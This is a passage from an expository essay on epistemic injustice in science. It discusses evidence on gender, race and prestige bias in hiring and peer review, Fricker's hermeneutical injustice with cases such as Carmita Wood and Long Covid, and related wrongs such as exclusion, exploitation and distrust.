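In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci and Williams (2026) argue that belief in pervasive bias against women survives because scientists and the media keep repeating weaker studies, while people who challenge the belief face attacks. The 248 American academics they surveyed overestimated the bias in every area.

In seven experiments on tenure-track jobs, academics compared or rated male and female applicants with matched records. They favoured the woman in six of them. The exception was the oldest, a 1999 experiment with 238 psychologists. In an experiment that Ceci and Williams published in 2015, most groups of professors preferred a woman to an equally qualified man by two to one, although male economists had no preference.

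Jussim's wider count, which includes junior posts, has three experiments that found bias against women and seven that found bias against men. He gives a total of 616 participants for the three and 14,975 for the seven. The larger total seems to count some ratings as participants, because Jussim gives 9,054 for one German study where Ceci and Williams give 1,882. With their figure, the total would be about 7,800, still far more than 616.

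The preference for women may be weaker than a two-to-one ratio suggests, because even a slight preference can settle the choice between otherwise identical candidates. The German study, *Gender biases in assistant professor recruitment* (Solga, Rusconi and Hofmeister, 2025), found an advantage for women in every discipline but described it as rather small. In an earlier study by Solga's group, women's average rating on whether to invite them to interview was 19% of a standard deviation higher than men's. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a random woman's rating would be higher than a random man's about 55% of the time.

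Ceci and Williams also cite real hiring decisions. In biology, women earned 45% of American doctorates in the period studied, but made up 26% of applicants for tenure-track jobs and received 34% of the offers. This counts against the idea that committees routinely rejected women because they were women. But a fair committee would produce the same figures if the women who applied were stronger on average than the men, so the figures do not establish that committees preferred women. An example Ceci and Williams give from computer science makes this explanation plausible. Women in that field applied for 6 jobs each and men for 25, and the auditors who collected the figures concluded that women were much more selective about where they applied.

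Published criticism has focused on what the 2023 review left out. In a commentary, Anne Preston accepted that women can expect similar rewards to men for much of their work, but argued that academic careers are still organized in ways that drive women out. Alexandra Garr-Schultz and colleagues pointed to "masculine defaults", standards that reward traits such as competitiveness and self-promotion while undervaluing collaboration. If a committee applied such a standard identically to John and Jennifer, an experiment with matched CVs would not reveal the problem.

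Ceci and Williams agree that women face barriers, including the clash between competing for permanent academic jobs and having children in the same years. They also report that women are more likely to leave at every rank, and cite other researchers' findings that men's work is cited more and that men are invited more often to coauthor papers. But they deny that these barriers amount to evaluators preferring a man to an identical woman. If they are right, much of women's absence from science is a matter of distributive injustice or unfair institutions rather than Fricker's testimonial injustice. Testimonial injustice could still contribute to the gaps in citations and authorship, since there scientists decide whose work to notice.

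Their evidence that critics are being silenced is weaker. In a survey they call informal and unscientific, they emailed 40 researchers and received 21 replies, 18 of which described threats or harassment. One respondent reported that two philosophers had demanded the retraction of work denying gender bias, arguing that such denial resembles climate change denial. That is an objection to the effects of publishing the work and would not make its findings false.

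### Race

The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has long awarded grants to Black applicants at a lower rate than to white applicants. In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) tested whether reviewer bias was one cause. They took 48 real proposals for the agency's main research grant and made four versions of each, using applicant names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Then 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals. The researchers found little or no bias by race or gender, and concluded that any bias they had missed must be negligible.

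Initial reviewers write long justifications of their scores. Cox, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*, explained that bias is less likely when people have plenty of information, take time to think and must justify their decisions. His colleague Patricia Devine warned that bias could still enter later, when panels sometimes debate a proposal only briefly. The experiment also kept applicants' reputations from influencing the reviews. According to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, the team told reviewers not to look at the references, in case they revealed who had really written the proposal. In ordinary review, reviewers often know the applicant or the applicant's friends.

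A study of nearly 1,600 promotion and tenure cases at five universities fits Devine's suggestion. It found no racial disparity in departments' recommendations or in the decisions of provosts (senior university officers), according to Inside Higher Ed. But in the college-wide committees that vote between those two stages, Black and Hispanic candidates received 7% more negative votes and were 44% less likely to win unanimous support. Members of these committees often come from other fields and may rely more on general impressions. Because the study compared real candidates with different records, it could not rule out every other explanation the way an experiment could.

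Experiments with CVs have given conflicting results on race. The physicists in the study by Eaton and colleagues rated Black and Latino candidates as less competent and hireable than white and Asian ones. In a later experiment, described by Stewart-Williams in *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, Deborah Wu and Nilanjana Dasgupta asked 796 tenured biologists and chemists whether a colleague deserved promotion. The professors rated the same CV more highly under a Black name than a white one, and under a woman's name than a man's. Wu and Dasgupta collected their data in 2020 and 2021, around the time of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They suspect that the professors were compensating for bias they had become more aware of, and caution that the result may not hold now that American politics has turned against diversity programmes.

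### Famous names

The effect of prestige is easier to find. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by two authors at the same university: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, then a little-known research associate. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. More than 20% of the reviewers who saw Smith's name would have accepted the paper as it stood, but fewer than 2% of those who saw Inoua's would have.

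That study used only one manuscript, and the two names differ in more than fame, so assumptions about ethnicity or nationality may have contributed. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 submissions to a computer science conference, each assigned to two reviewers who could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and two who could not (double-blind review). Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation under double-blind review would have a chance of about 35% under single-blind review if its author was famous, or 41% if the author worked at a top company.

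Some of this could be sound reasoning, since a distinguished record is a reason to trust the parts of a paper that referees can't check. Reviewers can also reasonably expect slightly less of a paper when they learn that its author is little known, since an anonymous author might have been eminent. But the reviewers in the finance experiment had the whole paper to judge, and it is hard to believe that the author's name justifies a difference of 42 percentage points in the rejection rate.

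Whether prestige bias is testimonial injustice depends on whether prestige counts as a social identity. Unlike race, sex or class, prestige matters mainly within a profession. Contempt for people from minor universities could still be an incidental injustice, like the scientists' contempt for philosophers in Fricker's example. It is harder to call it testimonial injustice when a reviewer is simply impressed by a Nobel prize, because the reviewer need not think badly of any group.

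Prestige bias can also disadvantage people by other identities. If children of poor families seldom reach famous universities, reviewers who favour those universities will disadvantage people by class, even without thinking about class. Anderson's institutional account covers this case well. Prestige bias also counts against Fricker's claim that credibility is not scarce. A conference has a limited number of places, so an author who is believed too readily may take one from somebody with a better paper.

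### Removing the names

Double-blind review is the obvious remedy for discounting by identity, and it should work best where reviewers can judge the work without knowing its author. Grant applications are harder to make anonymous because they describe the applicant's earlier research and because NIH reviewers are supposed to consider the investigator and the institution.

Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, tested whether hiding applicants' identities changed the scores of 1,200 old NIH grant applications. The sample included 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists that had originally received similar scores, and 400 randomly chosen applications from white scientists. New reviewers read each application either in full or with identifying details removed. When reviewers read the full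 versions, they gave the matched white applicants better scores than the Black applicants (d = 0.20). Redaction halved the gap (d = 0.10) by worsening white applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores did not change.

If reputation explains this, the white applicants had a credibility excess. The researchers also consider another explanation, that applicants write proposals expecting reviewers to know who they are, and removing that information harms some proposals more than others. Their planned statistical test did not show that redaction affected the two groups differently (p = 0.17), so the halving could be due to chance.

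Part of the original gap may not have come from bias either. To match the Black applicants' scores, the researchers had to choose white applications that had scored below the white average. Some of these had probably been unlucky with their first reviewers and would be expected to score better with new ones. This would produce a gap between the groups even if every new reviewer was fair, but it would not explain why redaction narrowed the gap.

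Redacting each application also took staff between two and eight hours, and checkers another two to four. Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in about a fifth of redacted reviews. They did so more often for the randomly chosen white applicants (27%) than for the Black applicants (19%), so people with the most recognizable work may keep some of their advantage.

Hiding names removes preferences in either direction, so where professors now favour women or Black candidates, as in several of the recent experiments, it would remove that advantage. It also doesn't help people who never apply, or who are disadvantaged by a bad standard that evaluators apply to everyone.

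Even when evaluators know candidates' names, universities can change how they compare them. In *Evaluating Multiple Candidates Simultaneously Reduces Racial Disparities in Promotion and Tenure*, Masters-Waage and colleagues used a natural experiment in which some committees considered several candidates together and others considered one at a time. They calculate that joint evaluation raised a Black or Hispanic candidate's likelihood of promotion by 16.2%. Of the 289 professors they surveyed who had served on such committees, only 17% expected joint evaluation to help these candidates, while 43% expected separate evaluation to help them.

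## Hermeneutical injustice: when shared concepts are missing

A hearer with no prejudice against a speaker may still not understand what happened to her, because neither of them has a concept that fits it. This can be a case of hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice, the second of Fricker's two main forms of epistemic injustice. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, published a year before her book, Fricker (2006) set out to define this injustice and the wrong it does.

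### The parts of the definition

On Fricker's account, a person suffers a hermeneutical injustice when four things are true:

1. The person has had a significant experience, meaning one that they need to understand or need someone else to understand.
2. The concepts that their society shares do not fit the experience.
3. This gap exists at least partly because the person's group had an unfairly small part in making the shared concepts.
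4. The gap puts the person at a disadvantage that other people do not share.

Fricker calls this unequal participation hermeneutical marginalization. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, explains how it produces gaps in shared concepts. Journalists, politicians, academics and lawyers make and spread many of these concepts, so a group with few members in these professions has little influence on how everyone else describes the world. Fricker adds that people try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand. Those who dominate these professions may therefore never name a problem that troubles only other people.

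Fricker explains the unequal disadvantage with an analogy, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a country that gives everyone free health care except dentistry. Nobody has dental cover, but only people who cannot afford a dentist suffer for it.

### Carmita Wood

Fricker's main example comes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's movement. In 1974 Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell University. A distinguished professor brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and once cornered her in an elevator and kissed her. Wood asked for a transfer, but the university refused, so she quit and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the official rejected her claim.

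Wood then went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who ran a consciousness-raising group, where women compared their experiences. Several of Farley's students had similar stories. The group decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. Someone suggested "sexual harassment", and everyone agreed at once. The phrase came too late to help Wood, who never got her benefits.

Wood could have said that the professor flirted with her too much or made her uncomfortable. Clanchy explains why this would not have helped, using the philosopher Rachel Fraser's idea that a concept fits if it leads the hearer to the right conclusions. An official who heard that the professor had made Wood uncomfortable would probably not have concluded that he had seriously wronged her, but might have if told that he had sexually harassed her.

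The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but only Wood lost her income. Fricker thinks lacking the concept was bad for him in one way, because it kept him from grasping what he was doing, though it also protected him from complaints.

### When a gap is only bad luck

In her 2007 book, Fricker contrasts Wood with someone who has a medical condition that affects their social behaviour and that doctors do not yet understand. This person cannot explain their own behaviour, and other people may treat them badly because of it. The person may suffer as much as Wood did. But if the condition is obscure only because medicine has not advanced enough to explain it, nobody has unfairly kept the person's group from shaping the concepts it needs, so Fricker calls this bad luck rather than injustice.

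Illness can still involve hermeneutical injustice, however. In another of Fricker's examples, Wendy Sanford learned about postnatal depression at a women's group in the late 1960s. Until then, she and her husband had blamed her for how she felt. Fricker counts this as an injustice because she thinks women's marginalization explains why people understood the condition so poorly.

Telling the two apart therefore means asking whether the concept would have existed sooner if the group had had a fair say. The answer is usually uncertain. The question is easier to answer in Wood's case, because the women found a name soon after they began comparing experiences. It is much harder to answer for a disease that doctors could not have identified without a new kind of test.

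Fricker also applies the concept to someone who is not generally powerless. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, a religious fanatic stalks a white, educated journalist named Joe. Joe phones the police, but the officer's questions about threats, injury and damage don't fit his situation. Fricker calls this an incidental injustice because Joe's marginalization is limited to this one matter. Clanchy objects that Joe does not belong to a marginalized group at all, and proposes that the gap need only result from the marginalization of some group, not necessarily the victim's own. Joe's case would then count, but the professor who harassed Wood might also count as a victim of hermeneutical injustice. Fricker's version rules this out because a gap that works to someone's social advantage is not an injustice to them.

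### When the concept exists and others will not use it

Wood's case suggests that nobody understands an experience until someone supplies the missing concept. Several philosophers object that marginalized groups often understand their experiences very well and that other people fail to listen.

Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that Fricker was wrong to call the dominant group's concepts "collective". Mason wrote that gaps in these concepts may involve two kinds of unknowing. Members of a marginalized group may be unable to understand their own experience, as Fricker describes. Or they may understand it while members of the dominant group remain ignorant of it and are to blame for their ignorance.

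In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus developed a theory of this blameworthy ignorance, which she called wilful hermeneutical ignorance. People depend on one another for concepts, and their position in society affects which concepts they need. People in dominant positions can dismiss the concepts that other groups have worked out, and so keep misunderstanding what those concepts describe. Pohlhaus applied this to Tom Robinson's trial, where Fricker had seen mainly a failure to believe him. Paciscopi describes the refusal as deliberate. This makes it harder to prove than a simple gap, because someone who has never come across a concept has not refused it.

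Pohlhaus's term describes what is wrong with the hearer. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting harm to the speaker, who cannot contribute what she knows, contributory injustice. In *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, Clanchy (2026) distinguishes this from Fricker's hermeneutical injustice in two ways. First, the speaker always belongs to a marginalized group that already has good concepts for her experience, so she understands it herself. Second, she fails to get it across because of her hearer's wilful ignorance, whereas Wood failed because women had been marginalized.

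Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replied that her account had always allowed for groups with concepts of their own. By "shared" concepts she means only those that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. She arranges cases on a scale. Wood's case is "maximal" because at first Wood could not fully understand her own experience. Joe's is "minimal" because he could have explained his problem to almost anyone except the police. In "midway" cases, a whole community understands something that outsiders do not. Fricker's example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain, as Mike and Trevor Phillips describe them. White people talked about whether Britain would accept or reject the newcomers, who thought of themselves as British citizens and did not believe that Britain had such a choice.

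Fricker still holds that hermeneutical injustice has no individual perpetrator. A hearer who resists a new concept out of self-interest is to blame for resisting it, but not for the wider inequality that kept the concept from spreading. Other hearers are to blame only if they could reasonably have noticed that they lacked a concept.

Fricker also separates missing concepts from missing knowledge. British films about the Second World War left out the black soldiers who had fought in it. The philosopher Charles Mills calls this sort of thing "white ignorance", but Fricker points out that audiences had every concept they needed to understand that black soldiers had fought, and lacked only the facts. Similarly, medical researchers who record patients' sex but never compare results for men and women already have the concept they need but fail to use it.

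Fricker's reply successfully defends her definition, because Wood's own group became a midway case as soon as it had a name for harassment that employers did not know. But the critics' distinction is still useful because the remedies differ: people need time and freedom to work out a concept that nobody has, whereas a concept that one group already has needs to be learned by others. Groups do not always want to share their concepts. The writer Alice Walker recalled that her parents, in the segregated American South, taught their children to see white people as stunted, and talked about them as if they were the weather. Fricker suggests that keeping such ideas within the community could be a source of strength.

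Clanchy's 2026 paper proposes a different remedy, which is to stop requiring people to explain themselves to get what they need. Wood needed the official to understand her mainly because her benefits depended on it. If the state had paid people who quit their jobs without asking for a reason, she would have had an income whether or not anyone had a concept of harassment. Clanchy argues that removing such requirements can also prevent contributory injustice, because it does not depend on persuading unwilling hearers to learn anything. This would help people who need money or medical care, but it does much less for research, where the purpose is often to understand people's experience.

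### What counts as a shared concept in science

Scientists share concepts that are more formal than everyday ones, such as the diagnostic categories they use to choose which patients to study. Survey questions limit what respondents can report, and the variables in a dataset limit what analysts can compare. Outcome measures determine what researchers count as improvement, which is why patients and scientists argued over the measures in the PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Philosophers have begun to ask whether algorithmic profiling and generative AI also create conceptual gaps.

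Fraser's test applies to these concepts as well. If a study lists patients as "recovered" on the day they leave hospital, readers will conclude that they are well. The category is ill-fitting if many of them still cannot climb the stairs. This can happen without anyone doubting a patient's word, because the form has no place for the answer, as with Joe and the police officer.

Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, make a stronger demand, based partly on the experiences of two trans women. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, translate what participants say into academic terms, and the paper argues that this implies the participants' own concepts are wrong. It recommends starting from a community's vocabulary and claims that everyone has a right to label their experiences as they see fit.

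Fricker's account is narrower than this, because it requires the existing concepts to be inadequate. A researcher may have good reasons to keep a standard term that participants dislike, such as comparing results with earlier studies. Often the researcher can also record participants' own words and show how they correspond to the standard categories. Ajmani and colleagues do not claim that their approach would improve every project.

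### Long Covid

Early in 2020, health authorities said Covid-19 typically lasted about two weeks in mild cases and three to six weeks in severe ones. Some people who had never been in hospital were still ill months later. They had no diagnosis, and many had no positive test because tests were scarce.

In May 2020 Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid on Twitter. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) traces how the term spread from patients through the press to doctors and governments within a few months. The World Health Organization published a clinical definition of "post COVID-19 condition", its name for the illness, in October 2021 after consulting a panel that included patients.

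Patients also did research. Hannah Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort*, surveyed 3,762 people in 56 countries who had been ill for more than 28 days. The team, which included members of a patient-led research group, asked about 203 symptoms. After six months, the most common were fatigue, feeling worse after exertion, and difficulty thinking. A study that required a positive test would have excluded 2,742 of the respondents (73%). But the team recruited largely through support groups and social media, so the survey cannot show how common the illness was.

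The case clearly meets three of Fricker's conditions. The illness mattered greatly to the people who had it, the official categories did not fit it, and the gap did not harm people who recovered in two weeks. It is less clear that marginalization caused the gap. The virus was only months old, so at first these patients closely resembled Fricker's example of a person with an undiagnosed condition. But doctors already knew that some infections could lead to long illnesses, and people with chronic fatigue syndrome had complained for decades that doctors dismissed them. If those patients had had more influence on medicine, doctors might have expected some people to stay ill after Covid-19.

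Most people with Long Covid had not belonged to that earlier group of patients. This makes it harder to say on Fricker's account that they suffered a hermeneutical injustice, but on Clanchy's revised account they could have, because the gap need only come from the marginalization of some group, even one they did not belong to. Once patients had named the illness, a doctor who knew the concept and refused to consider it could also have done them a contributory injustice, unlike a doctor who had not yet heard of it.

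On the opposing reading, a new disease created a gap and medicine closed it unusually fast. In July 2020 Angelo Carfì and colleagues reported that 87% of 143 patients discharged from a hospital in Rome still had at least one symptom about 60 days after falling ill. Many of the patients who promoted the term "Long Covid" were academics or doctors, with far better access to journals and officials than Wood had. This reading fits the first weeks of the pandemic well, but the Rome study included only patients who had been in hospital, so it could not have revealed lasting illness in people who had stayed at home.

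The new concept broadened research to include people whose illness had counted as mild, and it made the evidence more complete. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. In 2021 the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated how many people had lasting symptoms after a confirmed infection, and the result depended heavily on the definition used.

| Definition | After infection | Comparison group |
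|---|---|---|
| Any of 12 common symptoms 12 to 16 weeks later | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Symptoms continuously for at least 12 weeks | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| The person describes themselves as having Long Covid 12 weeks later | 11.7% | Does not apply |

Tracy Beth Høeg, Shamez Ladhani and Vinay Prasad argued in 2023 that broad definitions and a lack of proper comparison groups had led many studies to exaggerate the risk of Long Covid. In a French study of 26,823 adults by Joane Matta and colleagues, people who believed they had had Covid-19 were more likely to report many lasting symptoms. Once the researchers took belief into account, a positive antibody test was linked only to loss of smell. Antibody tests miss some infections, so this result does not rule out a link between the virus and the other symptoms, but it shows why researchers could not simply count cases using the patients' category. They had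 good reason to take the patients' concept seriously and also to define it more narrowly for some purposes.

### Brain studies of transgender identity

Some neuroscientists compare the brains of transgender and cisgender (non-transgender) people to find out how gender identity develops. In *Epistemic Injustice in Brain Studies of (Trans)Gender Identity*, Llaveria Caselles (2021) argues that these researchers impose poor categories on the people they study and ignore better ones.

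Llaveria Caselles analysed ten papers published between 2011 and 2018. The four earliest did not explicitly define gender identity, although it was their main subject. They checked trans participants' identities against psychiatric criteria but did not report how they established cisgender participants' identities. Some researchers classed trans men who were attracted to women as homosexual, which treats them as women. The studies also divided people into male and female, which left out non-binary people, who do not identify simply as men or women.

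Other concepts were available. Some scholars take a biosocial approach, treating gender identity as the result of an interaction between biology and social experience, partly because experience changes the brain. Daphna Joel and colleagues examined more than 1,400 brains and concluded that most are mosaics of features that do not fit a male or a female type. In 2013 American psychiatrists replaced the diagnosis "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria", so that the diagnosis described a person's distress rather than treating the identity itself as a disorder. According to Llaveria Caselles, the early brain studies completely ignored the biosocial and mosaic approaches, and the later ones changed their terms without fully rethinking their concepts.

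Llaveria Caselles makes two accusations, one about fellow scientists and one about trans people, and the first is weaker. The researchers whose ideas the neuroscientists ignored had university posts and published in scientific journals. Llaveria Caselles concedes that the two sides do not differ in gender identity, race or class, and argues that the power difference lies in one side's challenge to dominant ideas. That difference alone does not fit Fricker's account, whose central cases involve prejudice about social identity or a group's unfair exclusion. Scientists also ignore rival theories because they think them mistaken. One neuroscientist told Llaveria Caselles that the mosaic view did not match his or her own data. In 2016, Adam Chekroud and colleagues argued that patterns across many brain features can still distinguish men from women.

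The accusation about trans people comes closer to meeting Fricker's conditions. Gender identity matters greatly to them, and research on it may affect laws and medical care. Llaveria Caselles argues that medical and legal systems have long denied trans people credibility about their own identities by making them depend on experts' assessments, and this is plausibly marginalization. Since trans people already have concepts for their experience, the gap would lie in the neuroscientists' understanding, as in Fricker's midway cases. But Llaveria Caselles interviewed only the neuroscientists, not the people they had scanned, so the study does not show whether those people found that the categories fit them poorly or what they lost as a result.

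The interviews give mixed evidence of wilful ignorance. Llaveria Caselles approached eleven researchers and analysed interviews with three, after a fourth withdrew. One resisted most of the alternative approaches, another already accepted many of them, and the third was open to some but doubted that non-binary identities were real. Llaveria Caselles openly sides with these approaches and warns against generalizing from so few interviews.

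A defender of the studies could say that their categories were deliberate simplifications. One interviewee said that such research needs groups as "clean" as possible, and another had chosen a simple contrast between trans and cisgender people because earlier researchers had used it. A study limited to people with a clear diagnosis could reach accurate conclusions about them, as long as the researchers did not extend those conclusions to gender identity in general. The reporting may also have been worse than the methods. One interviewee recalled giving both trans and cisgender participants a questionnaire about gender identity, and admitted that the papers never mentioned it.

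Llaveria Caselles also finds a contradiction in the theory behind the early studies. According to this theory, hormones before and around birth permanently shape the brain as male or female. The genitals develop earlier, so the two can differ, and proponents use this to explain why some people are transgender. Llaveria Caselles concludes that researchers who accept the theory cannot use a person's genitals or chromosomes as a reliable sign of how hormones shaped the brain. This goes too far, because proponents say such differences are rare, and a sign that is rarely wrong can still be reliable. The complaint about undefined terms is stronger, because if researchers do not say what they mean by gender identity, readers cannot tell what a difference between two groups of brains is supposed to explain.

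Even with these categories, the neuroscientists found evidence against their own theory. They had expected trans women's brains to resemble those of cisgender women, but found a mixture of features, and by 2016 they were proposing new explanations. Llaveria Caselles does not reanalyse any scans to see whether other categories would have changed the results. The clearest harm is therefore to the breadth of the research, which left out non-binary people and social experience. One interviewee recalled that a supporter of the mosaic view had asked to test it on a supervisor's data, but the supervisor refused. The test might have shown whether the choice of categories affected the findings.

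## Other wrongs to knowers in research: exclusion, exploitation, appropriation and damaged trust

The supervisor who refused to share brain data with a supporter of the mosaic view may have understood the request and not doubted the other scientist's honesty, but the test still did not happen. Testimonial injustice concerns whom hearers believe, and hermeneutical injustice concerns which concepts people share, so neither covers every way of excluding people from research or exploiting what they know. Philosophers have named several other wrongs to describe such cases.

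### Shut out of research

Epistemic exclusion means shutting people, topics or methods out of the making of accepted knowledge without good reason. The idea owes most to Kristie Dotson, who focuses on exclusion that persistently reduces people's ability to take part in a community of knowers. Research also depends on justified exclusion. For example, a journal does not wrong an inventor by rejecting plans for a perpetual motion machine.

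Dotson joined the psychologist Isis Settles and others in a 2021 study of 118 faculty of colour at one American research university. In interviews, the faculty described official rankings that gave their kind of scholarship little value and informal signals from colleagues that it did not count. A promotion committee can give a candidate's work little value while accepting that everything in it is true, so the candidate need not have a credibility deficit. But interviews cannot establish how good the work was, so they cannot show whether it was undervalued.

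Exclusion can also prevent a research career from starting. Hunt and Blease (2024), in *Epistemic injustice, healthcare disparities and the missing pipeline*, describe the barriers facing disabled people who want to do health research in Britain. Joanne Hunt, who has an energy-limiting illness and is largely confined to home, had spent more than three years looking for an accessible PhD programme. One leading university offered distance-learning PhDs in psychology but not in sociology, and the need for a laboratory did not seem to explain the difference. Universities had also let students work remotely during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

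Hunt and Blease treat such barriers mainly as hermeneutical injustice, because they keep disabled people from helping shape shared concepts. That may be a long-term effect, but the universities needed no new concept to understand a request to study from home, so "exclusion" describes the immediate wrong better. Hunt's experience is evidence that the barrier exists, but not of how many people it stops. Hunt and Blease also cite figures that put disabled people at 11% of the British workforce in STEM and health, against 14% of the rest of the workforce. The gap could have arisen at school, at university or in hiring. Hunt and Blease accept that some laboratory work cannot be adapted for everyone, and that being ill does not automatically make someone an authority on illness.

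### Informants and fellow inquirers

Christopher Hookway's example of a student whose good question is ignored rests on a distinction between two ways of regarding a person. One can ask whether the person is a reliable source (the informational perspective) or whether they can contribute to a shared inquiry by raising questions, suggesting explanations and judging what is relevant (the participant perspective). A research team may believe every answer a patient gives and still never consider that the patient might have a useful idea about what to ask.

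The philosopher Heidi Grasswick calls this kind of wrong participatory epistemic injustice. It can occur between scientists and the public or among scientists. Irzık and Kurtulmuş give an example from economics in *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science*. Phyllis Deane worked closely with the economists who developed gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's economic output. She argued that GDP should include work done at home, and devised ways to measure that work. The United Nations nevertheless adopted a standard that left out unpaid care work, much of which women do.

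According to Luke Messac, the expert committees that set the standard had few female members, and those women were the ones who stressed household production. Irzık and Kurtulmuş suggest that participatory injustice played a part but was probably not the only reason for leaving out housework. Economists could also have excluded it because it has no market price, which would make this a disputable choice of method rather than an injustice to Deane.

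### Exploitation and appropriation

People can also be wronged when others are eager to learn from them. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain uses that term for cases in which privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about their oppression. The work is unpaid, unrecognized and emotionally tiring, and it takes time from other things. Those who demand it are often sceptical by default, so convincing them takes more work.

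Suppose a medical school repeatedly asks its only Black epidemiologist to explain to other teams how racism affects patients. The epidemiologist gets no pay or authorship, and each team wants fresh proof that the problem exists. The epidemiologist would look uncooperative by refusing but loses research time by agreeing. The teams' work may improve, so exploitation can wrong a person while making the science better. A paid adviser who was free to decline could give the same explanations without being exploited. Berenstain's term "epistemic exploitation" covers only cases where people have to explain their own oppression, so it does not cover simply underpaying the people who label data for AI systems, though that may also exploit them.

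Dunne and Kotsonis (2022), in *Epistemic exploitation in education*, examine some of the wrongs that this practice supposedly involves. Teaching is a useful test for the concept because a classroom discussion of racism may need to draw on someone's experience of it. An invitation to share such experience lacks the compulsion in Berenstain's definition if the student can easily decline, but a student may find it hard to refuse a teacher who will grade their work.

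Epistemic appropriation happens when a marginalized group's ideas spread but the group is left out. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) identifies two harms: the ideas become detached from the people who developed them, and powerful people then use them in ways that disproportionately benefit themselves. Contributory injustice is almost the reverse, because hearers refuse to use a group's concepts at all.

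Both of Davis's harms would have occurred with long Covid if hospital researchers had adopted the patients' term, credited it to one another and won grants for studies that did little for the patients. The term would still have been just as useful for finding cases, but science would have lost out later if patients who had seen this happen stopped sharing their ideas.

### When distrust is reasonable

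The wrongs described so far mostly affect people as contributors to knowledge. Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, considers people who need knowledge that others have produced. Epistemic trust injustice means depriving a group of the conditions under which it could responsibly trust science. The argument has several steps:

1. Most people cannot check scientific findings for themselves, so they can use them only by trusting scientists.
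2. Trust is responsible only if it takes account of the evidence about whether scientists are competent, honest and attentive to the interests of the people relying on them.
3. Some groups have good evidence that scientists have mistreated or ignored them.
4. It is therefore reasonable for members of these groups to withhold trust, even from findings that happen to be true.
5. As a result, they lose access to knowledge they need.

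Irzık and Kurtulmuş give the example of African Americans and the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Someone who knows this history has a reason to doubt medical researchers, and other patients may not have that reason.

Bayes' theorem shows how two people can reason equally well and reach different conclusions. Suppose both think it 50% likely that a new drug is safe, and a health agency then announces that it is. One has found that the agency makes such announcements nine times as often when a drug is safe as when it is not, and so becomes 90% confident. The other belongs to a group that the agency has misled before, and has evidence for a ratio of only 1.5. This person becomes 60% confident, which may be too low to risk taking the drug. If the drug is safe and effective, the second person misses out on it without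 making any mistake.

This discount is not a testimonial injustice against the agency, because it reflects evidence rather than prejudice. Satta and Davidson (2019), in *Pernicious Epistemically Justified Distrust and Public Health Skepticism*, emphasize that others' past wrongdoing can justify distrust that still harms the person who feels it. Scientists and their institutions therefore have to become more trustworthy and give people evidence of the change, for example by reducing conflicts of interest, rather than tell people to be less suspicious.

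Grasswick's argument supports only as much distrust as the evidence justifies. Abuse by one agency is a weaker reason to doubt a result that independent researchers in several countries have confirmed. The claim that a particular group avoids a treatment because of past abuse also needs evidence, since cost, distance or a recent bad experience could have the same effect.

### What science owes the public

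A group could have every reason to trust scientists and still lack the knowledge it needs because nobody has done the research. Irzık and Kurtulmuş set out four requirements that science must meet to distribute knowledge justly. The table lists each requirement with one of their examples of a failure to meet it.

| What justice requires of science | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Produce the knowledge that citizens need to make decisions about their own lives and the common good | After Hurricane Katrina, many people in New Orleans could not find out whether it was safe to go home |
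| Produce the knowledge that officials and professionals need to serve the public justly | Until 1997, the standard for diagnosing osteoporosis in men was the bone density of young white women, which led to underdiagnosis |
| Avoid helping anyone to manufacture ignorance | The tobacco industry funded research on other causes of cancer to create doubt about smoking |
| Avoid neglecting any group when deciding which errors to risk | Criteria for heart attacks reflected men's typical symptoms, so doctors missed heart attacks in women |

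The last requirement concerns choices that evidence alone cannot settle. For example, narrow criteria for diagnosing a heart attack will miss some real ones, while broad criteria will lead to unnecessary treatment. Someone has to decide how to balance these errors, and that decision can be unfair if it protects one group better than another.

These requirements apply only where justice already calls for public action, as it does for health and safety. Gaps in knowledge about black holes, for example, do nobody an injustice. Ignorance that results from an honest error or a very difficult problem is bad luck, as in Fricker's example of the undiagnosed condition. More urgent needs can also outweigh a group's claim to knowledge, though Irzık and Kurtulmuş think society would then owe the group some compensation.

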